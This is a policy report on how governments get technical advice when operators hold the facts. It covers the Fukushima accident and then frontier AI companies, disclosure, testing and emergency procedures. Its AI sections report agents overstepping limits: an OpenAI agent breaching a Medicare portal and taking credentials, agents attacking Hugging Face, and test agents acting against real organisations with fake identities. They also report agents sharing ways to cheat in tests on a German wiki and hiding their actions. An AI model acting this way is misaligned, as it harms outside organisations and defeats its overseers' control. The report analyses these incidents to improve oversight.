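| r is greater than 1 | Factual, with limited data | Ask companies how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
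| Limits on computing power will not prevent a rapid acceleration | Factual, with mixed evidence | Ask companies whether small experiments still predict how large models behave |
| Governments should be able to slow AI research | Mainly values | Set out the risks, the benefits that a delay would postpone and the scope for abuse, then leave the choice to ministers |

The last claim is also partly factual, because ministers need to know whether anyone could verify that a company had slowed down. Advisers should tell ministers which answers would affect their decision. A minister who thinks even a small chance of losing control justifies preparing to slow AI research does not need to wait for a better estimate of r.

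## Getting technical facts from the operator in the Fukushima accident

In an industrial accident, the company that runs the plant usually has most of the facts that official advisers and their critics need. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese government depended on the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), for almost everything it knew about the reactors. TEPCO itself did not always know what was happening inside them.

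### What TEPCO knew and what the government heard

The three reactors that were running when the earthquake struck shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and melts if it loses its cooling water. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a backup system that can cool a reactor without electric pumps. Operators in the control room came to suspect that the condenser was not working, but according to International House of Japan (2026), their suspicion did not reach the plant's emergency headquarters. Meanwhile, TEPCO executives told the prime minister, Naoto Kan, that the batteries for the cooling systems would last about eight hours. TEPCO's later analysis suggested that the fuel in Unit 1 had begun to break down by about 7pm, just over three hours after the tsunami.

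The official plan was for TEPCO to report to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which would inform the prime minister's office. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes how badly this worked. TEPCO's head office had a live video link to the plant, but hardly anyone in NISA's emergency centre knew about it, and NISA sent nobody to the head office to watch. Instead, NISA staff questioned TEPCO liaison officers, who had to phone their colleagues for answers. NISA often told the plant to do things that workers there had already done. It did not install its own video terminal until 31 March.

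NISA also had inspectors at the plant, who could have checked what TEPCO reported. Five of them left at about 5am on 12 March, after rising radiation had cut them off from the satellite phone in their vehicle. Four came back the next day, but they stayed in a protected building, passed on figures that TEPCO gave them, and left again on 14 March.

In the prime minister's office, officials gathered information in the basement, where mobile phones did not normally work, while ministers made the main decisions on the fifth floor. The TEPCO executives advising those ministers learned from television that the Unit 1 building had exploded on the afternoon of 12 March.

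Facts that were available were not always made public. On 12 March a NISA official said publicly that the core of Unit 1 might be melting. The prime minister's office objected that it had not been told first, and NISA began clearing its announcements with that office, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). On 14 March another NISA official played down the possibility of a meltdown. TEPCO's manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core, and by then the company's damage estimates were far higher, but it did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. In 2016 a review for the company found that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

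### Why Kan looked for other advisers

Kan, who had studied applied physics, asked detailed questions. NISA's head, Nobuaki Terasaka, had studied economics and could not answer many of them. The government's other official source of expertise was the Nuclear Safety Commission, a panel of five experts chaired by the nuclear engineer Haruki Madarame.

The commission was supposed to advise as a group, with help from outside specialists. It called in 25 of them on 11 March, but only four arrived that day because the earthquake had disrupted transport. Madarame spent much of the first few days in the prime minister's office, away from most of his staff, answering questions from memory. On the morning of 12 March he flew with Kan to the plant and told him that hydrogen would not explode, because nitrogen filled the containment vessel around the reactor. But hydrogen had leaked into the outer building,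 which blew up that afternoon.

In the evening Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the nuclear chain reaction. Madarame did not rule it out, and a TEPCO executive phoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to ask him to stop pumping. Yoshida pretended to comply but kept pumping. The Investigation Committee criticised all the experts in the room for failing to give Kan a proper answer. Any of them could have told him that a restart was very unlikely, and that stopping the water was much more dangerous than continuing.

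The commission also failed to follow up on its own good advice. On 13 March it recommended iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid, for people whose contamination exceeded a set level. It faxed this advice to NISA's emergency centre, but the advice never got beyond the centre. Commission members suspected this but did not pursue it, because they saw their job as only to advise. The town of Miharu gave out tablets on its own initiative on 15 March and ignored an order from the prefecture to take them back.

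Kan began appointing his own advisers. On 16 March he made Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert at the University of Tokyo, a special adviser to the cabinet. Kosako's team made about 60 recommendations in less than three weeks, but it had no defined legal relationship with the ministries, which were unsure what to do with its advice. The team could challenge how officials interpreted the data, but it got its information about the plant mainly from the government's nuclear headquarters, which relied on TEPCO.

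Kan also went to TEPCO directly. He visited the plant on 12 March, but the Investigation Committee thought he should have considered sending someone else, since he was running the response to the whole disaster. His visit to TEPCO's head office on 15 March is easier to defend. He believed the company was about to abandon the plant, which TEPCO denied, and he set up a joint headquarters at the head office, where officials could see the information TEPCO was receiving. But the Investigation Committee warned against copying this arrangement, partly because other power companies have their head offices outside Tokyo. It wanted the government to be able to get the same data in its own offices.

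### What SPEEDI could show

Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radioactive material would travel and what dose people would receive. It combined weather forecasts and terrain with the "source term", meaning which substances were escaping, how fast and when. A separate system was supposed to supply the source term from the plant's instruments, but the accident cut off its data.

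The staff who ran SPEEDI therefore assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount. In a model like this, the dose at any place is roughly proportional to the size of the release, so a town that receives 50 times as much as another from a tiny release will also receive about 50 times as much from a huge one in the same weather. The resulting map can show which direction is the most dangerous, but not whether the dose there would be harmful. It also cannot show when a release will happen, which mattered because the wind kept changing.

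Most officials assumed that SPEEDI was useless for evacuation without a source term, an estimate of the radioactive release. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* explains that the government's guidelines recommended using SPEEDI calculations that assumed a one-unit release to decide where to measure radiation. Nobody had settled whether officials could also use these calculations to guide an evacuation, or who would do so if the emergency centre near the plant failed, as it did. The government did not publish a SPEEDI map until 23 March.

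By then thousands of people from the town of Namie had taken shelter in its Tsushima district, northwest of the plant. On 15 March the wind carried a large release in that direction, and rain and snow brought it to the ground. The Investigation Committee concluded that the one-unit results could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. The parliamentary inquiry was more doubtful and thought that officials could not have used SPEEDI to set the evacuation zones without a source term.

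Both inquiries are partly right, because the maps could not have shown the government how far to evacuate people, but they could have supported a warning such as "if there is a release this afternoon, the wind will carry it towards Tsushima". Officials would have had to update the warning as the forecast changed, and some families might have moved into the path of a later release. In 2014 Japan's new regulator decided to base evacuations on the state of the plant and on measured radiation instead of on such maps. Local governments can still use such models to prepare their evacuation plans, and Japan's atomic energy agency has developed a faster way to compare results for different conditions (JAEA 2021).

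### Why countries gave different advice

| Government | Advice | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 March: leave the area within 20 km. 15 March: stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | Ministers' and advisers' judgement as conditions worsened |
| United States | 16 March: US citizens within 50 miles (80 km) should leave | A computer model that assumed severe damage |
| UK | 15 March: follow Japan's advice. By 18 March: stay 80 km away; consider leaving Tokyo | SAGE's scenarios, then concern about spent fuel and disruption |

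American officials had little reliable information about the plant either. The head of the US nuclear regulator told Congress that the spent fuel pool at Unit 4 had lost its water, but later inspections found that it had not. The 80 km zone was still reasonable for the few Americans who had to move. For Japan, it would have meant moving around two million people instead of about 78,000. It covered 16 times the area of the 20 km zone, although about half of it was sea. Evacuation was also dangerous, and more than 40 patients from Futaba Hospital and a nearby care home died during or after being moved.

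Neither circle matched the contamination, which was worst in a strip that extended more than 30 km northwest of the plant. On 17 March a Japanese team measured 170 microsieverts an hour about 30 km away. At that rate, six hours outdoors would exceed the normal annual limit for the public. But the government waited until 22 April to tell people in the village of Iitate, about 40 km from the plant, to leave. These measurements didn't come from TEPCO, so the company cannot be blamed for that delay.

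UK Prime Minister David Cameron asked the GCSA, John Beddington, whether British people should leave Tokyo. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013) reproduces the minutes of SAGE's first meeting, on 13 March. The committee had no direct information from Japan and relied on international organisations and websites. Its reasonable worst-case scenario was that one reactor would melt through its vessel and throw radioactive material 500 metres into the air, while the wind blew towards Tokyo. Even then very little would reach the city, more than 200 km away, and people could protect themselves by staying indoors.

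SAGE did not need to know the state of the reactors to judge whether people needed to leave Tokyo. BCCJ Acumen's *The “Nuclear Sideshow”* (2011) quotes Beddington's explanation that TEPCO's website and international sources showed roughly how much radioactive material the plant held. SAGE could use that amount to set an upper limit on the danger to a distant city. When the Cabinet Office asked for a more extreme scenario, SAGE considered releases from three reactor cores and from spent fuel equivalent to six more. Its members still agreed unanimously that nobody needed to leave Tokyo.

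The advice about the area around the plant was much less secure, because it depended on what was happening at the plant. The first scenario involved only one reactor, although the tsunami had damaged several at once. Beddington briefed the cabinet on 15 March. In *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011), a minister complained that events had gone beyond the worst case Beddington described within a day of the briefing. According to World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*, Beddington had also said that the problems would be within 30 km of the plant even with the wind blowing towards Tokyo, but contamination at Iitate showed that this was wrong.

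The UK then advised people to consider leaving Tokyo, which seemed to contradict SAGE. In notes that Tozen Union published as *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, Beddington attributed this advice to disruption to transport and supplies, and said the 80 km zone was a precaution against a fire in the spent fuel. Wright's sources said ministers had ordered the change because they felt earlier briefings had underestimated the danger. Both accounts may be true. France had also urged its citizens to leave the Tokyo area. Beddington said the French advice was "not based on science", although a government may reasonably be more cautious than its scientists.

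On 25 March, Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, drew up the country's own worst case, in which another explosion forced workers to leave and the spent fuel then overheated. The government kept the result secret, and *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2025) reports that it included evacuating Tokyo. Kondo's result does not prove SAGE wrong, because SAGE had asked whether people would be safe indoors while a radioactive cloud passed, whereas Kondo also asked where the soil might be too contaminated to live on. Ministers who compare two worst cases need to know what question each was meant to answer.

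### The school limit and Kosako's resignation

On 19 April Japan's education ministry said schools could use their playgrounds normally if the radiation was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It based this limit on 20 millisieverts a year, the top of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for people living in contaminated areas after an accident. The ministry assumed that children spent eight hours a day outdoors and 16 indoors, where the dose rate was 40% of the outdoor rate. Over a year that gives 3.8 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365, or about 20,000 microsieverts (20 millisieverts).

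The normal limit for the public is one millisievert a year. Kosako resigned on 29 April, saying in tears that he could not accept a limit of 20 millisieverts for primary school children, either as a scholar or as a human being. By a common rule of thumb, a dose of 20 millisieverts adds about 0.1 percentage points to an adult's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and more to a child's. Scientists are unsure of the effect at such low doses, but better data would not have settled how much risk to accept to keep schools open.

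The Investigation Committee criticised the ministry for explaining the limit badly and for not trying harder to reduce children's exposure. The ministry later estimated that children would actually receive 10 millisieverts or less, and on 27 May it set a goal of one millisievert a year at school and offered to pay for removing contaminated soil. Parents had also been protesting, so it is hard to tell how much Kosako's resignation contributed to these changes.

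### The Diet commission and the cultural explanation

The Japanese parliament's inquiry, led by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators had told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, and had then asked the companies to write the justification for this. Both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem.

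In a passage that appears only in the English edition, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan, describes the English text as a convenience for readers abroad and the Japanese text as the official version. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture lets individuals avoid responsibility.

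Culture is also a poor explanation of why some people did better than others. The Investigation Committee found that staff at TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, generally checked that a new water supply worked before they switched to it, while staff at Daiichi shut off one system at Unit 3 without having another ready. Daini still had outside power, which made the work easier, but both plants had the same owner and national culture. NISA's conflict of interest was not uniquely Japanese either, since Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety during the BSE crisis.

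The International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) found some of the same weaknesses in Japan's response to COVID-19, including poor cooperation between politicians and scientists, so cultural habits may have played some part. But a government can change an organisation more quickly than a culture, and in September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a more independent regulator.

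### How advisers inherit the operator's mistakes

Advisers who depend on an operator for data get it late. Suppose a reading takes two hours to reach the advisers, who take an hour to agree on a recommendation and another hour to get it to the plant. The recommendation then arrives four hours after the reading was taken, and the fuel in Unit 1 began to break down in less time than that.

Advisers who depend on the operator for facts also miss what the operator has missed. Unit 1's managers did not know that its cooling had failed, so NISA, Madarame and Kan could not have learned it from them. A second panel of experts would have had the same problem, and its agreement with the first might have made everyone too confident. The same problem can arise in any field where companies hold most of the facts, as AI companies do.

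Advisers can reduce this dependence by looking for questions they can answer without the operator's latest data, as SAGE did for Tokyo. The UK has since made such work routine. Several agencies now jointly model the most likely and reasonable worst-case releases for SAGE, according to the Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident*. But for decisions about areas close to the plant, advisers need their own measurements, from equipment that can survive the accident. The earthquake and tsunami disabled 23 of the 24 radiation monitoring posts that Fukushima Prefecture had around TEPCO's two plants.

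## Advising on AI when the companies hold the expertise

A government can put radiation monitors outside a nuclear plant, but it has no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do before its developer releases it. This is an extreme case of information asymmetry, in which a regulated company knows much more about a risk than the government does. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, also employ many of the people who could explain the risk to ministers.

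### What the companies know

| What a company knows | Example from 2026 | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| What its unreleased models can do | A model that OpenAI never intended to release got into an Australian government website | OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later |
| What happened during training | OpenAI searched records of billions of training and test runs for misbehaviour | OpenAI notified the organisations it identified |
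| How it uses AI itself | Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August | Anthropic published the estimate |
| Incidents | OpenAI agents used a German website as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat in tests | Independent researchers found the messages, and Reuters reported them |

Outsiders can find some incidents without a company's help. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a group of researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. About half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, so the researchers inferred that the company had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported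 it, and did not say when it first knew.

But the researchers had only what the agents left on a public website. They could not see what instructions OpenAI had given the agents, or whether other agents were doing the same thing elsewhere. Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

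Even with full access, a government would struggle to search a company's records. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, the review would use up the $10 million annual budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in less than three weeks.

### The Medicare portal breach

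On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, which show how long the news took to reach people who could act on it.

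| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the website offline | 88 |
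| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

The flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded it, during which someone with worse intentions could have used it. The agency had not noticed the breach on its own. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information.

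The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, just as TEPCO did not know that the cooling at Unit 1 had failed. Immediate notice from OpenAI would have saved about 29 days. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. A government therefore needs companies to monitor their own agents closely, and it should give those companies a contact who can reach ministers and technical staff at any hour.

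The government also depended on OpenAI for an account of what the model had done. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September gave the same reassurance. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company now said that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia was checking its own logs, but the briefing did not tell the minister whether the reassurance came from those logs or from OpenAI. Advisers who pass on a company's finding should say that it came from the company and whether anyone else has checked it.

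### Executives as advisers

Governments can draw on a company's knowledge by appointing its executives as advisers, hiring its staff, testing its models by agreement or compelling it to disclose what it knows. PCAST, the US president's science council, relies mainly on executives. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* lists the 13 people Trump appointed in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The physicist John Martinis is the only one who is not a technology executive. Trump's first-term council had seven academic scientists among its 13 members, and President Biden's had 19 academic researchers among its 28, according to Scientific American.

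In October, the White House's AI task force decided to ask PCAST for a report on AI risks. The executives on PCAST bring some advantages to that work. They know what their companies could do at short notice, and can promise a change or order their staff to find an answer on the spot. A president who chose them is also more likely to listen to them.

The case against them is stronger. The report may have to consider rules that would cost the members' companies a lot of money. PCAST has this conflict of interest but lacks much of the information that might justify it, because none of the 13 works for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems. A chief executive is also unlikely to have read the training records.

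Much depends on who writes the report. Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, prepare most of PCAST's reports. They could take written evidence from all the frontier AI companies and publish the data behind each conclusion. The president could fill some of PCAST's 11 remaining places with researchers who have no stake in the conclusions.

Appointing executives is easier to defend when a body openly represents industry. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency set up in 2026, includes the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and the presidents of Rwanda and Estonia, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Its members can say what companies are willing to do, but governments should not treat its conclusions as an independent assessment of the risk.

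### Hiring or borrowing company staff

An engineer who has trained a frontier model knows what records a company keeps and which to ask for. The Vaccine Taskforce similarly gained from specialists. People who move into government can also become well-informed critics of the industry. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. He has since left. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports his warning that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

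But recruits' knowledge goes out of date, because the company may have much more capable models within a year of an engineer leaving. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent the engineer from sharing the most useful information, so officials should ask the company to waive it before making the appointment.

A secondment, in which an employee joins the government for a few months and then goes back, keeps the knowledge current and costs less. But secondees who expect to return have a reason to protect their employer, and may go back with a good idea of the government's plans. They are better suited to explaining records than to drafting recommendations. A government could keep secondees from working on their own employer's models, but those are the models they know best.

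Politics can also cut off this expertise, as it did in April 2026 when the White House removed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, from the US testing centre. Later that year, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from certain models, including its own non-American employees. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide until the department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. A foreign government that relied on a secondee from Anthropic would have suddenly lost its source of information.

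### Testing models by agreement

AISI can test many frontier models before their release. Its scientists can observe the models' behaviour for themselves, and they build up expertise that stays in government. But this access depends on voluntary agreements, and AISI lost some of it in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's national cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models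 from UK agency*.

The request had a reasonable purpose. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI also kept some of its access and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the companies now had to choose between giving the British testers access and keeping the goodwill of their own government.

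Access resumed in October, and The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. According to The Indian Express, he admitted that a country using foreign technology needs to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

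He was right to be cautious. An adviser should plan for the possibility of losing access in the week ministers most need it. AISI could also regularly publish a list of the major models it had not been able to test, with the reasons. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap over Mythos 5.1 in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, but ministers and the public should not have to wait for an MP to ask about such gaps.

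Testers who need a company's permission may also hesitate to criticise it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. The review also left out a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that groups like METR must weigh how hard to press a company against the risk of losing access. AISI faces the same choice, although its government backing lets it be blunter.

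Pre-deployment testing also misses models that companies never plan to release, and more goodwill would not change that. An agreement to test models before release would not have covered the OpenAI model that got into the Medicare website, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Agreements should apply to internal models too, at least once a company connects a capable one to the internet.

### Compulsory disclosure, audits and embedded evaluators

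The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. According to Nolan, they have 15 days, or two days in the most severe cases. Under the same 15-day rule, Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. That assumes the breach would have counted as serious, but Services Australia first rated the impact as "low". A reporting law should therefore cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage.

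No American law required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done on the German wiki. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which weakens the argument that such reporting would be too burdensome.

The duty to report has to fall on the developer. According to Butcher, the UK plans to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. This will help when operators notice a breach, but Services Australia could not have reported one it missed.

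Reports must also reach the people at risk. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. A government that receives such a report should have to warn the affected organisation and any other government concerned, or check that the company has done so.

The best objection to mandatory reporting is that it may discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched old records, and a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. The law should therefore also require companies to search their records, and let auditors check their work on a random sample the auditors choose. If one run in 1,000 contains a serious violation, a sample of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in a million, the auditors need about three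 million runs, so they would also need the company's computers and AI tools to read them.

Evaluators embedded in a company could be faster than auditors. One who could read OpenAI's security records might have warned Australia in August. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff can come to adopt their view of what is normal, and the inspectors at Fukushima mostly passed on TEPCO's figures. A public agency should pay and rotate embedded evaluators, who should be able to read the original records and report to the government without the company's approval. The outside auditors in the American companies' voluntary accord with the White House are a start, but a company can withdraw from it.

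Small countries find it harder to compel AI companies to open their records. A company might leave a small market rather than comply, though few would leave the EU market. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on a single reporting form and sharing what they receive.

On balance, compulsory reporting and inspection are the best foundation for advice, because they depend least on a company's goodwill. Testing of the kind AISI does is still necessary to check what companies report, and former company staff can help interpret those reports. Executives are most useful when they answer questions about the evidence, and should leave the conclusions to others.

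### The UN panel's conflicts of interest

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

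Some of the panel's links to industry were already public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. The panel's members include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report.

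Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the panel had named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the panel's report did not give the amounts, any conditions attached to the funding, or the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", and they were right, because the public cannot judge either way without fuller declarations.

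When the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced the nominees, he said they would all serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. That promise concerns how members will behave and does not remove anyone's salary or shares. Acknowledging conflicts of interest is better than denying them, but it helps readers only if the UN also says which members have conflicts and what work they stayed out of.

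The brief on Hugging Face gives little sign that the panel was protecting OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, says that OpenAI's agents got out partly because people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. Someone with a stake in a rival company might still gain from criticism of OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that such an interest affected the brief.

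Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but takes much of its evidence about AI's capabilities from developers and groups close to them. The panel would have this problem even if none of its members had ties to industry, because removing the four company employees would not give it better data.

The UN could still fix the AI panel's rules on conflicts of interest fairly easily. Governments left the panel's working methods vague when they created it, whereas the member states of the UN's climate panel decide its conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel could publish each member's employer, shares and research funding, and say in each brief who drafted it and who stood aside. This matters particularly for the briefs because they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

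Limiting the number of industry members would help less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. That would be 30% of a group of ten, whereas 10% of the whole panel work for large American companies. The initiative also proposed a separate advisory council for industry, which is better because it lets companies contribute what they know without writing the conclusions.

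### Member, witness or excluded: an invented example

Suppose a government forms a panel to advise whether Company A should delay the release of a new model. Officials have three candidates and must decide whether to make each one a member, call them as a witness, or exclude them. Members see all the evidence and agree on the advice. Witnesses give evidence and answer questions, then leave before the members discuss it.

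| Candidate | Decision | Main reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current employee who runs Company A's safety tests and owns £2 million of its shares | Witness | She knows things that nobody outside the company does, but would lose money if the panel recommended a delay | Little, while she works there |
| A former employee who left nine months ago and has sold her shares | Member | She understands the company's records and no longer gains from its success | If she still held shares, she should be a witness |
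| An academic whose laboratory depends on Company A for two of its six researchers' salaries | Excluded | Other academics have the same knowledge without the conflict | If he were the only expert on an important test, he should be a witness |

If a delay cut Company A's share price by 5%, the current employee would lose £100,000. She may be honest, but the public could not be expected to rely on that. The panel should ask her for written answers and the original test records, and ask an outside tester to look for anything she left out. Selling her shares would not qualify her for membership, because her salary and career would still depend on the company.

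The former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or resent the company. She should declare both possible biases, and another panel member should assess any work she did. If Company A will not release her from her confidentiality agreement, she can still tell the panel which documents to request.

A conflict of interest is worth accepting only when the person brings something the panel cannot get elsewhere. This is why a panel might hear from an employee with shares but turn away an academic whose interest is smaller. The academic could still join a panel on a subject that does not affect Company A or its competitors. Officials should not exclude everyone who has ever had a grant from an AI company, because industry funds so much AI research that few experts might be left. Someone with a small grant that ended several years ago could be a member, as long as the published list of members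 mentions the grant.

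## Preparing scientific advice for an AI emergency

News of the Medicare breach took nine days to pass through the Australian government to the prime minister's office. A government can avoid much of this kind of delay by deciding beforehand who hears about an AI incident first, which scientists to call, and what they must tell ministers and by when. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens" in UKTN (2026).

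### A procedure for the first two weeks

A complete procedure would have six steps, and a government can finish all of them before anything goes wrong.

1. Agree on triggers. The advisers should meet automatically if an AI agent gets into the systems of two or more organisations without permission, if someone steals a frontier model, or if a developer cannot shut down one of its own agents. These triggers do not depend on anyone's first guess about how serious the incident is, which for the Medicare breach was "low". SAGE normally waits for COBR to activate it, but an AI incident may spread widely before ministers can meet.

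2. Name a lead and two deputies. The lead decides whether to convene the advisers and signs their advice. This person should not run the agency that tests models, because that agency may have caused the incident. The AI Security Institute has described how it ran one hacking test 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to get the code approved. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is impressive, but ministers would still have needed someone else to tell them how serious it was. In the UK the GCSA could do this.

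3. Clear a roster of experts. Security vetting can take months, so it has to happen early. The roster should cover AI testing, network defence, accident investigation, forecasting, behavioural science, economics, law and engineering for the affected industry. It needs more names than officials might expect. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of being free on the day, independently of the others. With two names in each of the eight fields, the chance of filling every field is only 25%. With four names in each, it is 81%.

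4. Sign access agreements. Each frontier AI company should provide a contact who answers at any hour, and promise to hand over an agent's instructions and activity records within 12 hours. It should also release its staff from confidentiality when they talk to the advisers. The agreement should cover models that the company uses only internally, and say what happens if another government objects to the sharing.

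5. Write the standing questions. What happened, and who says so? Is it still happening? Who else is exposed? How bad could it get, and how quickly? What would contain it, and what harm would the containment do? Ministers can add questions of their own, but the advisers answer these every time, so a narrow question from a minister cannot hide a better option.

6. Fix the deadlines. Engineers should cut off a dangerous agent at once, without waiting for a paper. The deadlines are for decisions that only ministers can make.

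| Due after | What the advisers deliver | Decision for ministers |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | One page on what happened, which facts come only from the company, how bad the next few days could plausibly be, and the quickest ways to limit the damage | Whether to take emergency measures |
| 72 hours | Probabilities with confidence levels, two or three scenarios, options with their costs, and any dissent | How far to restrict the model or the systems it reached |
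| Two weeks | Findings that outside testers have checked, the likely cause, and what evidence would make the advisers think again | Whether to lift the restrictions, and what to change permanently |

Officials also need to rehearse. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, describes scenarios that the Government Office for Science developed. An exercise based on one of them, with AI companies taking part, would quickly show whether any emergency phone numbers were out of date.

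### An invented incident

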